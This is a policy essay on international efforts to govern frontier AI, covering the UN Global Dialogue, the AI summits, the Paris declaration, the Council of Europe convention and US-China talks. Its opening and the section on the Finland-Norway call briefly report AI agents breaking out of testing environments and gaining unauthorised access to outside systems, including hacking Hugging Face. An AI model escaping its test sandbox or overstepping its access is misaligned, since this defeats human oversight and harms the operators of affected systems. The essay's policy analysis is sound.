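The panel has still been fairly quick. By the time world leaders met in New York in September 2026, it had described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) connects this and similar incidents with the attention AI received that month. In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five delegations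 four years earlier.

### What the Global Dialogue can decide

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue's first session in July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its subjects included the cultural and linguistic effects of AI, open-source software, access to computing and the safety of AI systems.

Governments cannot open treaty negotiations under the Dialogue's existing mandate. The most they can do is agree on the "common understandings" planned for New York in May 2027, which would not be legally binding.

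UNEP's working group could not adopt a treaty either, but after 1985 it had to prepare a protocol in time for a scheduled conference, which gave delegates a text to negotiate and a reason to settle their differences. The Dialogue has no mandate to draft anything that would bind states.

In January 2026, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed that the Dialogue go beyond a summary and produce a roadmap with several annexes. One annex, written with help from regulators and the scientific panel, would have been a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. Another would have been a negotiated declaration on AI and the reliability of information. Neither would necessarily have been binding, but a shared method of testing models would have been a useful start, since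 governments cannot easily set limits on capabilities they do not know how to measure.

The speeches in Geneva also suggest that governments would struggle to write a mandate. EJIL: Talk! compared the written statements and found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Many participants called for some coordination of rules but offered little on where governments should deal with risks to peace and security. Access to AI technology was the only recurring theme that seemed likely to lead to commitments.

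There is a reasonable case for patience, since UNEP also spent its first four years on research before it had orders to work on a convention. After its 2027 review, the General Assembly could likewise use the panel's reports to choose a subject and then give a working group a deadline. The subject would have to be much narrower than the Dialogue's present agenda. UNEP's negotiators struggled with just five CFCs and a few halons, and a single negotiation on language diversity, open-source software and dangerous capabilities would probably fail.

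The Dialogue is also too narrow because it excludes military AI. Governments may use the same frontier model for office work, cyberattacks and military planning. A treaty covering only civilian AI could leave a large gap, unless it limited the development of the most capable models for any purpose. The Assembly would have to change the Dialogue's mandate, or create a new body, before negotiators could discuss that.

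Cihon and colleagues describe the UN's Internet Governance Forum as a possible warning. It discusses many questions that cut across internet policy, but it had no mandate to consolidate even a set of principles. The Dialogue is slightly better placed, because governments must at least try to agree on some wording in 2027. If they fail, or if the wording is too vague to instruct anyone, the Dialogue may become another annual conference.

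### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026 a group of leaders asked UN members to go further. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised a joint statement, published on 21 September as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders refer to recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems, and they make three requests:

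- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in all regions to obtain expertise.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

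The launch text has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The statement remains open, so the number may have risen again. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not among the first signatories.

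The third request is the closest that a sizeable group of leaders has come to asking for something like the ozone arrangements. Verification would require checking what states or companies are building, and a meeting that had to take place once models reached a set level would be harder to postpone than an annual discussion. But the leaders promise very little. They ask UN members to "explore" an institution, set no deadline and do not mention a treaty. They list mandatory testing among the things companies should do, but do not promise to pass laws requiring it. It is also unclear whether the institution would belong to the UN or simply include its members.

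Guterres was more specific at a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November. He called for states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026) describes a more modest request, that member states begin discussions. He also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about incidents and near misses. The Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September statement, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and a Secretary-General can only propose a negotiation, which member states would have to order.

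### The vote on Russia's draft resolution

Very soon after the Barbados summit, possibly the next day, governments had a chance to vote on the UN's role in AI. Russia had introduced a draft resolution in the Second Committee, the General Assembly committee for economic and development questions. The draft affirms that the UN should bring countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI in development, and it supports the scientific panel and the Dialogue. Its wording is close to what supporters of a universal host want.

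The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42. The higher figure is probably correct, because it brings the total to 183 states, the same number that took part in another vote at that meeting, on sand and dust storms. The 79 supporters were well under half of the UN's members. The draft is not yet an Assembly resolution, as the full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

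The countries that voted no gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Britain objected to the lack of consensus. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

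Norway voted against the draft too. Its prime minister had helped launch the call for an international institution two months earlier, and the leaders of Canada and Australia had signed it. These governments evidently did not see a vote against Russia's text as a vote against a larger UN role. Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and that probably did not help win over European governments.

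Mexico voted for the draft but wanted states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the Dialogue's second session. UNEP also ran short of money in 1987 to bring experts from developing countries to the ozone talks. Governments that cannot afford to send anyone benefit much less from belonging to a universal forum.

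A government can support a UN forum without wanting limits on its own conduct. It may expect more influence there than in a Western club, or it may want access to technology. The 79 votes are therefore not good evidence of support for binding restraint. The draft also excluded military AI, and Russia was then refusing to accept the word "negotiate" in the weapons talks in Geneva.

The vote also weakens the argument about forum shopping. In August 2025 member states let the Dialogue go ahead by consensus, but fifteen months later they could not agree on a text that supported it. Bringing all of them into one forum had not ended the competition between blocs, which were now disputing who should write the resolutions.

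### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. According to Mills, it repeated this in October 2026 in a document called the "Xiong'an Vision", which also promises developing countries more cooperation on open-source AI. But that July it had hosted the Shanghai conference where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues see this as a sign of China's ambition to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance.

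The two positions may be compatible. China could use the new organisation to share technology and train officials while leaving rules to the UN. Many specialised bodies already work alongside the UN in this way. An agreement to set up an organisation is also far from an agreement to limit AI, so competing rules may not appear for some time.

The organisation could still become a rival forum. Its 29 signatories make up only about 15% of the UN's membership, fewer than its name suggests, but China is a powerful sponsor that can offer models, computing and money. If China became dissatisfied with the UN talks, it could take its proposals there instead, and governments that relied on Chinese technology would have a reason to follow. The United States and China would each be unlikely to accept rules from a body the other had founded.

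Any government can announce a forum that is open to the world, which is a problem for the case for a universal host. UNEP had little competition as host of the ozone talks. The European Community and the Toronto Group prepared their positions separately, but neither set up a competing organisation and invited other countries to join. A UN host for AI talks would face existing competitors and would have to persuade their sponsors to bring proposals to the UN.

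### Speed and design

Cihon and colleagues warn that central institutions are often slow to create, especially when many countries take part. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties by its end and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Talks on new technologies tend to be especially hard when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments, and both conditions apply to AI.

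An eleven-year process would be nearly useless for frontier models, which change greatly within a year. Supporters can find a partial answer in the ozone record. UNEP took eight years to get from the research plan to the Vienna Convention, but governments adopted the Protocol thirty months later and could then tighten its limits without ratifying a new treaty each time. Negotiators on AI could copy this by putting the principles and voting rules in the treaty and leaving the technical thresholds to regular adjustments. They would still have to complete the first stage, which nobody has suggested a convincing way to shorten.

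A central body may also be hard to change once it exists, or easy to influence, since companies need to lobby only one institution. Cihon and colleagues mention undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic and the International Labour Organization's trouble reforming itself in the 1990s. They add that a prominent AI body that failed could discourage governments from trying again. Separate forums are safer in this respect because they are unlikely to all fail at once.

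Having many forums is not obviously better when it comes to lobbying, though, because a large company or a powerful government can afford to send people to all of them, while a small country or a charity cannot. Designers can also make a central body easier to change, for example by giving it an expiry date, requiring regular renegotiation or adding new subjects one at a time. The General Assembly has done a little of this by making the Dialogue's future depend on the 2027 review.

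### Wide membership or strict rules

A harder objection is that the more a treaty demands, the fewer states are likely to join. Cihon and colleagues doubt that a central AI body could have both strong rules and all the major powers as members. They point to the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which negotiators avoided most binding obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States left anyway.

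Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation to the Delhi summit in February 2026, said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (eNCA, 2026). In September he told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not drift toward it. Explaining its vote against an earlier UN resolution on military AI, the US delegation warned of "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States therefore objects to central authority itself, and changing the membership or the voting rules would not meet that objection.

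One reply is that states can use the same host without all accepting the same obligations. All states could join a framework convention with light obligations, and those that were ready could adopt stricter protocols under it. Cihon and colleagues favour a similar arrangement, a modular framework in which a critical mass of states can go ahead on particular issues. Developing countries would keep their place in the talks, and the United States could take part without accepting every limit.

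The same difficulty arises when the stricter protocol has to take effect. An AI protocol could copy the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule for entry into force but count computing power instead of consumption. If the United States holds about 75% of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, as the scientific panel estimates, the protocol could not take effect without US ratification. Negotiators could set a lower threshold, but if the United States stayed out, the states that joined would be limiting themselves while most of the world's frontier computing remained outside the protocol.

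Supporters can fairly answer that governments change their minds. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one later, and it could move back. The European Community opposed cuts in CFC production in 1985 but accepted them in 1987, when UNEP had a draft ready and a conference planned. A UN working group on frontier AI could likewise prepare definitions, testing methods and a draft treaty for a US government that wanted one, perhaps after a serious accident. This preparation would cost little compared with what governments and companies spend on AI, and the chance to have it ready is probably the best practical argument for starting now.

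A host would not necessarily bring about the change of mind. Cihon and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle may be geopolitical, in which case a new institution could use up scarce political attention and draw discussions away from bodies that already have some experience. They note that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support from the beginning, and that their strength may simply have come from that support. A UN host for AI would begin without it.

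## The case for building rules through several smaller forums

Supporters of smaller forums want the governments and companies that are ready to accept some rule to do so now, in whatever setting suits the subject, and to bring in others later. They would not wait for American backing, or for 193 governments to agree on a mandate. The AI summits, the G7 and the Council of Europe have all worked more or less this way, as did a group that met in Paris in November 2026.

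### What small groups can do

The simplest argument for smaller forums is that they can move faster. In May 2023 the G7 leaders started talks on advanced AI, called the Hiroshima process. By the end of October they had published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build the most capable systems. UN members took eleven months after promising a Global Dialogue to agree on how to set it up. Non-binding texts can also spread quickly from one group to another. In 2019 the G20, whose members include China and Russia, adopted AI principles taken from a list the OECD had published a month earlier.

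Companies can also take part directly in summits, making promises in their own name. In treaty talks they can advise or lobby delegations, as the CFC producers did, but they cannot sign. Their direct participation is useful because private companies build nearly all frontier models and know more about them than governments do. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, proposed bringing the leading AI labs into the summits' core group, at least as observers. They thought the summits had already strengthened safety teams' position inside the companies. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, so they had a stake in the proposal.

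A failure in one forum also does less damage when there are others. Governments left frontier AI out of the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, but nine months later a smaller group made it the main subject of a declaration in Paris. With only one forum, supporters of limits would have had to wait for its next meeting and hope for a more receptive host.

The claim that matters most for binding restraint is that voluntary promises become binding over time, because governments and companies that have tried out a rule and learned how burdensome it is find a binding version easier to accept. Velasco and colleagues give the example of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which built on promises that companies had made at the summits. The code is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. The promises did gain legal weight,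 but this happened inside the EU, which already had a legislature and courts. The duties fall mainly on companies that do business there, and no government accepted a new limit on its own conduct under international law.

### The theory of regime complexes

Research on regime complexes gives this view some theoretical support. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the idea in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). Governments were making rules about the ownership of seeds and plant genes in trade, patent, farming and environmental bodies. Raustiala and Victor noticed that existing rules elsewhere always shape what negotiators in this position can agree on. Governments also engage in forum shopping, choosing the body that suits them best, and the rules from these parallel talks often conflict, leaving officials to reconcile them later.

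In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that governments differed too much in their interests, and knew too little about the costs of cutting emissions, to build one comprehensive climate system. Governments had instead created a loose set of institutions that included the UN climate treaties, clubs of large economies and the Montreal Protocol, since many ozone-destroying chemicals are also greenhouse gases. Keohane and Victor thought this arrangement let governments use different rules for different parts of the problem and change one part without renegotiating the rest. But they warned that it could also become incoherent and leave nobody accountable.

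In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to AI. They found that the rules were mostly non-binding and mixed military and civilian subjects, and that no institution had taken the central role. They cite an inventory that counted 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations and 154 by national authorities between 2015 and 2021. They expected governments to shop for forums in AI, as they had in other fields, and conflicting rules to follow, but left both questions to later research. China's new organisation and Russia's draft resolution at the UN suggest that they were right about forum shopping.

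AI fits Keohane and Victor's conditions well. Nobody knows what frontier models will be able to do in three years, and the United States, Kenya and Norway have few interests in common. A single treaty with fixed technical limits could go out of date before it took effect. Separate forums would let governments revise their testing standards every few months while a slower body worked on legal duties.

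The theory explains why AI has so many forums much better than it shows that they will produce limits. Flexibility also makes it easy for governments to do very little. World greenhouse gas emissions kept rising for years after Keohane and Victor's article appeared, so the climate example is not especially encouraging. Tallberg and colleagues also mention research on "ethics washing", in which companies sign up to voluntary guidelines while avoiding regulation. This is a danger for any forum that depends on corporate promises.

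### The AI summits from Bletchley to Geneva

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm and that they would work together on the risks. Both the United States and China signed, which has been rare for any text on this subject. The declaration contained few promises that a government could clearly break, but some practical work followed. Governments commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which has since been delivered. Britain and the United States also set up national AI safety institutes to test models. Both institutes still exist, though their governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025.

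At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These are still the strictest promises from the summit series. Each company agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life and to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable. If it could not keep the risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to present their plans by the next summit.

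The companies kept these promises only in part. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that several companies had still not published their plans almost two years later, and that their record on transparency and outside evaluation was uneven. They faced no penalty for this. Each company also set its own risk thresholds, so it could keep its word by choosing a level it never expected to reach.

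Ten governments and the EU signed a separate leaders' declaration in Seoul. China did not sign it, but a leading Chinese developer signed the companies' commitments. This supports the argument for letting companies sign for themselves, although a Chinese company's voluntary promise offers little assurance if Beijing wants something different.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, France widened the agenda to include the future of work, innovation and culture. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The US vice-president, J.D. Vance, used the summit to argue against heavy regulation. The statement set no new limits on frontier models, so it gave governments and companies very little to comply with.

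India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was larger again, with delegates from more than 100 countries and a stated focus on the practical benefits of AI. Its declaration, which 91 countries and organisations eventually endorsed, took much of its language from earlier UN resolutions and did not mention frontier AI. According to IAPS, the companies' new promises were much milder than those in Seoul. The companies agreed to share anonymised information on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. These promises are useful, but they would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

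The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi text, but by then the hosts had dropped the subject that the United States and China had both accepted at Bletchley. The number of endorsers grew from 29 to 91 in a little over two years, while the promises on frontier AI became weaker. Summits need no treaty or UN vote, but they face the same trade-off between wide membership and strict rules as plans for a universal host.

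Industry expressed much more worry at the Delhi summit than governments did in their declaration. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. He suggested an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Governments did not include the idea in the declaration.

Velasco and colleagues had seen the problem coming. In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, they warned that the series could lose its focus and that later hosts might know less about advanced AI than Britain and South Korea did. They pointed out that the Montreal Protocol had succeeded partly because its scope was clear. They recommended splitting the summits into two tracks:

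- The first would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. It would include the countries with the strongest AI industries or expertise, along with the leading companies, and these countries would decide the agenda together.
- The second would cover the wider benefits and social effects of AI, with many more countries and an agenda set by the host.

A small permanent staff would support both tracks. The past, current and next hosts would plan together, and officials would hold technical meetings between summits to check whether governments and companies had kept their promises.

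Organisers have adopted little of this. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a July update from Oxford University's Martin School, found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, and concluded that this limited its long-term effect on policy. Governments had at least announced hosts through 2028, which gives organisers more time to plan. Switzerland could put frontier AI back on the agenda in Geneva in June 2027, but the next host could remove it again.

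The proposed reforms would make the summits more like the ozone talks, with permanent staff, a narrow subject and expert meetings between the main conferences. Supporters of small forums evidently want much of what UNEP provided, and differ from supporters of a universal host mostly over who should take part. But a permanent staff also needs a goal, and the summits have never had a negotiating mandate like UNEP's.

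### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. Nine governments and nine companies signed the resulting text, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, instead reports six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI of Japan. The Dutch list is probably more reliable on the governments, since it comes from one of them.

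The signatories describe the declaration as building on earlier work in several forums, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the 2026 G7 meeting in Evian and the leaders' call for control of frontier AI that Finland and Norway had organised in September. This is how supporters expect a regime complex to work, with each group taking over useful parts from the others. The main promises are as follows:

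- **Evaluation.** The signatories will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that people can compare them. The framework is to cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over AI systems.
- **Shutdown.** Developers commit to building mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use.
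- **Incident reporting.** The signatories commit in general terms to share information and give early warnings. On the details they only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting on serious incidents, and will explore whether a new mechanism would help.

Developers also agree to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Governments agree to give whistleblowers a safe way to report serious risks. The signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the strength of that promise depends on how strict each country's standards are.

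The shutdown commitment is the most interesting because it applies before a company releases a model. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing, when no customer was using the system. But the commitment only requires a company to be able to stop a model, and the declaration does not specify when it must do so.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA is hardly an opponent of small forums, since Charles Martinet, a lead author on the 2025 memo in favour of the summits, was affiliated with it. Its complaint seems fair. In Seoul, companies had at least agreed in principle that some risks were too high to accept. A natural next step would have been to agree on the limits, but the Paris signatories did not do so. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, gave each party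 a base year, a percentage and a date.

The United States and China did not sign. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, so the US government was at least willing to listen. Google and Meta, two of the largest developers, did not sign either, though both had signed the earlier Seoul commitments. If voluntary promises steadily became firmer, one would expect companies that had accepted the early version to accept the next one too.

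The list of governments is similarly mixed. Britain, France and Japan were not among the first to sign the September call, but all three signed in Paris. Only five of the 20 countries whose leaders launched that call are on the Paris list, and Germany, Singapore and Spain are among those missing. The two texts came out seven weeks apart and dealt with much the same risks, yet mostly different countries backed them, so neither group can easily claim to speak for the other. The difference may be due to whom Macron invited or how little time governments had to decide.

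OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made promises that their own government did not. A treaty negotiation could not have produced these promises, and the companies' signatures matter more in practice than those of most of the governments that signed, which have few frontier developers to regulate. But a company can withdraw its promise whenever its board or its competitors give it a reason to.

### The Council of Europe's convention as a test

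The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has gone further than any other forum in turning principles on AI into international law. Its framework convention on AI is a binding treaty that governments negotiated in this regional forum, with a limited number of invited outsiders. We would therefore expect voluntary commitments on AI to have become firm obligations here, if they have anywhere.

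Counting preparation, the Council of Europe took longer to produce its AI convention than UNEP took to produce the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the AI convention back to May 2019, when the organisation's Committee of Ministers recognised the need to examine whether a legal framework was feasible. A study in December 2020 proposed a framework convention as one option, because detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to accept general ones, and rigid rules could hold back innovation. Formal negotiations began in 2022, negotiators finished the text in March 2024, and the convention opened for signature that September. The negotiations took about two years, compared with just over three for the Vienna Convention. With preparation included, the Council of Europe needed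 more than five years, while UNEP needed less than four from its order to begin work on a convention to the signing in Vienna.

The early drafts were stricter. They covered AI activities by both public bodies and private companies, and gave people specific rights, such as human review of certain decisions. In July 2023 negotiators removed the direct rules on companies and most of these rights. Critics blamed the United States, which took part although it is not a member, for weakening the safeguards and shutting civil society groups out of the drafting sessions. Stoyanova notes that any one country's influence is hard to establish because the talks were confidential. But it seems that a small forum that invites a powerful outsider may have to make concessions to secure its participation, just as a universal forum would.

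The text that the Council of Europe (2024) published leaves out most of what a treaty on frontier AI would need to cover:

- **National security.** Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still respect other international law.
- **National defence.** Defence is outside the convention altogether.
- **Research and development.** The convention does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
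- **Private companies.** Parties must apply the convention to their own public authorities and to companies acting on the authorities' behalf. For all other companies they must "address risks and impacts", but can decide how.

Stoyanova explains that the convention's official commentary lets governments meet this last duty through voluntary measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that the unclear duty is a serious weakness because the private sector builds so much AI, and calls the security provision a "blanket exemption". SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as saying that the obligations are so broad and have so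 many caveats that they raise serious doubts about legal certainty and enforcement.

Stoyanova is less pessimistic, arguing that general wording does not have to mean weak obligations, because parties must read the convention together with human rights law, and the convention's principles could help that law develop. This may well be true for a government that uses AI to decide who receives welfare payments. It is less convincing for frontier AI, where the main concern is often what a company builds and tests before release, because the research exemption would cover much of this work. The Paris declaration covers more than the treaty on this point, since it applies to training and internal use, but it is not binding.

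The convention has not yet entered into force either, although it needs only five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification as of late October, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from members. No EU country has signed separately, so the ratifications from members will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain.

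The Montreal Protocol entered into force in under sixteen months, despite having a much harder condition to meet. The AI convention has been open for signature for more than two years. This delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments will readily accept binding duties once they have agreed to the principles, especially when the duties are this light. However, governments may simply be slow, since many first have to check their own laws.

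Even the EU's ratification changed less than it might have, because the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which it had already adopted. Legislating first could still be useful, since other countries might copy the EU's rules and then find it easier to ratify. But national and EU legislation would then be the main source of restraint, and international forums would mostly record what governments had already decided at home.

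The convention would also be hard to tighten. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one reluctant government could block it indefinitely. The ozone treaty's parties could outvote such a government when they tightened existing limits. The AI convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and a protocol on frontier models could set stricter rules for the states that wanted them. Governments would have to negotiate that protocol separately, and it would probably have to address the exemptions for security and research. Its supporters would also have to persuade governments to ratify it, and most signatories have not yet ratified the convention itself.

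## The case for direct dealings between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026. Ten days later, their presidents discussed AI with each other in Shenzhen. Supporters of direct talks think such meetings matter more than anything a larger forum could declare, because most frontier developers are based in these two countries and must obey their governments. A limit that both governments accepted would apply to most frontier AI, but if one refused, the other would probably refuse too, for fear of falling behind.

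The scientific panel estimates that an agreement between the United States and China would cover all but about a tenth of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official, calls them "the two most consequential parties". China's Foreign Ministry has described them as "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

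Edelman also points out that private companies did much of the work of inventing AI, and that no state has a monopoly on it, unlike nuclear weapons. Two presidents can therefore make restraint work only if they can control their own companies. The US government exercised such control in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from the public altogether. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable after 18 days.

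MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes this as effectively a licensing system and thinks China is moving towards similar controls on its most capable models. Neither government was acting under an agreement with the other, but both could probably enforce one at home if they wanted to.

### A binding agreement or a modest exchange

Some supporters of direct talks want a binding agreement with limits that each side can check, as in nuclear arms control, while others want regular technical meetings with no negotiated limits.

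*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, sets out a detailed plan for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, which is less than companies already use for their largest models, and would monitor many smaller runs. They would also track AI chips and keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in monitored facilities. The plan relies heavily on verification because Scher and colleagues assume that the two governments do not trust each other.

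Chips are sensible to count because they are physical objects and few factories can make the best ones. But developers can partly get around a limit on computation. ICAS's *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter from a Washington think tank on US-China relations, describes one way, distillation, in which companies train a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a more powerful one. The White House has accused Chinese firms of doing this on an industrial scale. Scher and colleagues would also ban some kinds of research, but inspectors would find compliance with such a ban much harder to check than the location of chips.

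Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, wants something milder. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying the talks should aim for agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants tighter export controls, to keep the US lead as large as possible. China seems to have little reason to accept this combination, since it would face limits on its own models while losing access to more American chips.

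The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could create a mechanism for managing crises and agree on red lines for AI in areas such as cyber operations, biology and military escalation, but he does not expect arms control. The red lines would restrict some uses of AI but would not necessarily slow its development.

Even this is too ambitious for MacCarthy and Schonander, who want specialists from government agencies to meet often and compare how they test models and reduce risks. They suggest a short list of problems to start with:

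- AI systems that help people carry out cyberattacks.
- AI systems that make it easier to create or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.
- Errors, such as defective code or bad advice, that could do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to adopt safety measures for its own reasons, after hearing what the other has learned, and not only because the other has promised to do the same. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel". They want the talks to exclude export controls, China's access to American models and pressure on China to give up open-source AI. They think the two countries should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms, although red lines might come later, once the two sides have built some trust.

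The two camps differ mainly on whether the United States and China must trust each other before they can reach an agreement. Scher and colleagues treat inspections as a substitute for trust, while MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that two suspicious governments would agree to anything so intrusive. Judging by the talks so far, MacCarthy and Schonander are more realistic about the near future. But their plan never requires either government to give anything up, so it could meet its own goals without producing any binding restraint.

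In his separate article, MacCarthy suggests how modest talks might still lead to limits. A neutral technical body would write standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and auditors would test models against those standards before release. The United States could require websites that distribute models to check that foreign models had passed. China might set up a similar system or use the American one. Companies in both countries would then face real restrictions without a treaty, though each government could relax its own rules at any time.

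### What each government says it wants

The US government has given several reasons for rejecting global governance of AI. Vance said at the Paris summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, said that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape those bodies' standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

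The administration also sees its lead over China as a form of protection. ICAS quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". President Trump said in July that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win", according to Asia Times (2026). A government that believes this has little reason to accept an equal limit on both countries, because it could let its rival catch up.

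The US votes against the scientific panel's membership and Russia's draft resolution matched these statements. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the United States also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the United States was committed to dialogue on AI but would reject "a globalist scheme of control".

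ICAS contrasts an American approach that starts with security and limits access to trusted partners with a Chinese approach that starts with development and wide participation. It adds that both serve national competitiveness. China's stated preference for the UN also suits its own interests, because the United States can be outvoted in the General Assembly and many developing countries want the cheap, open models that Chinese companies offer.

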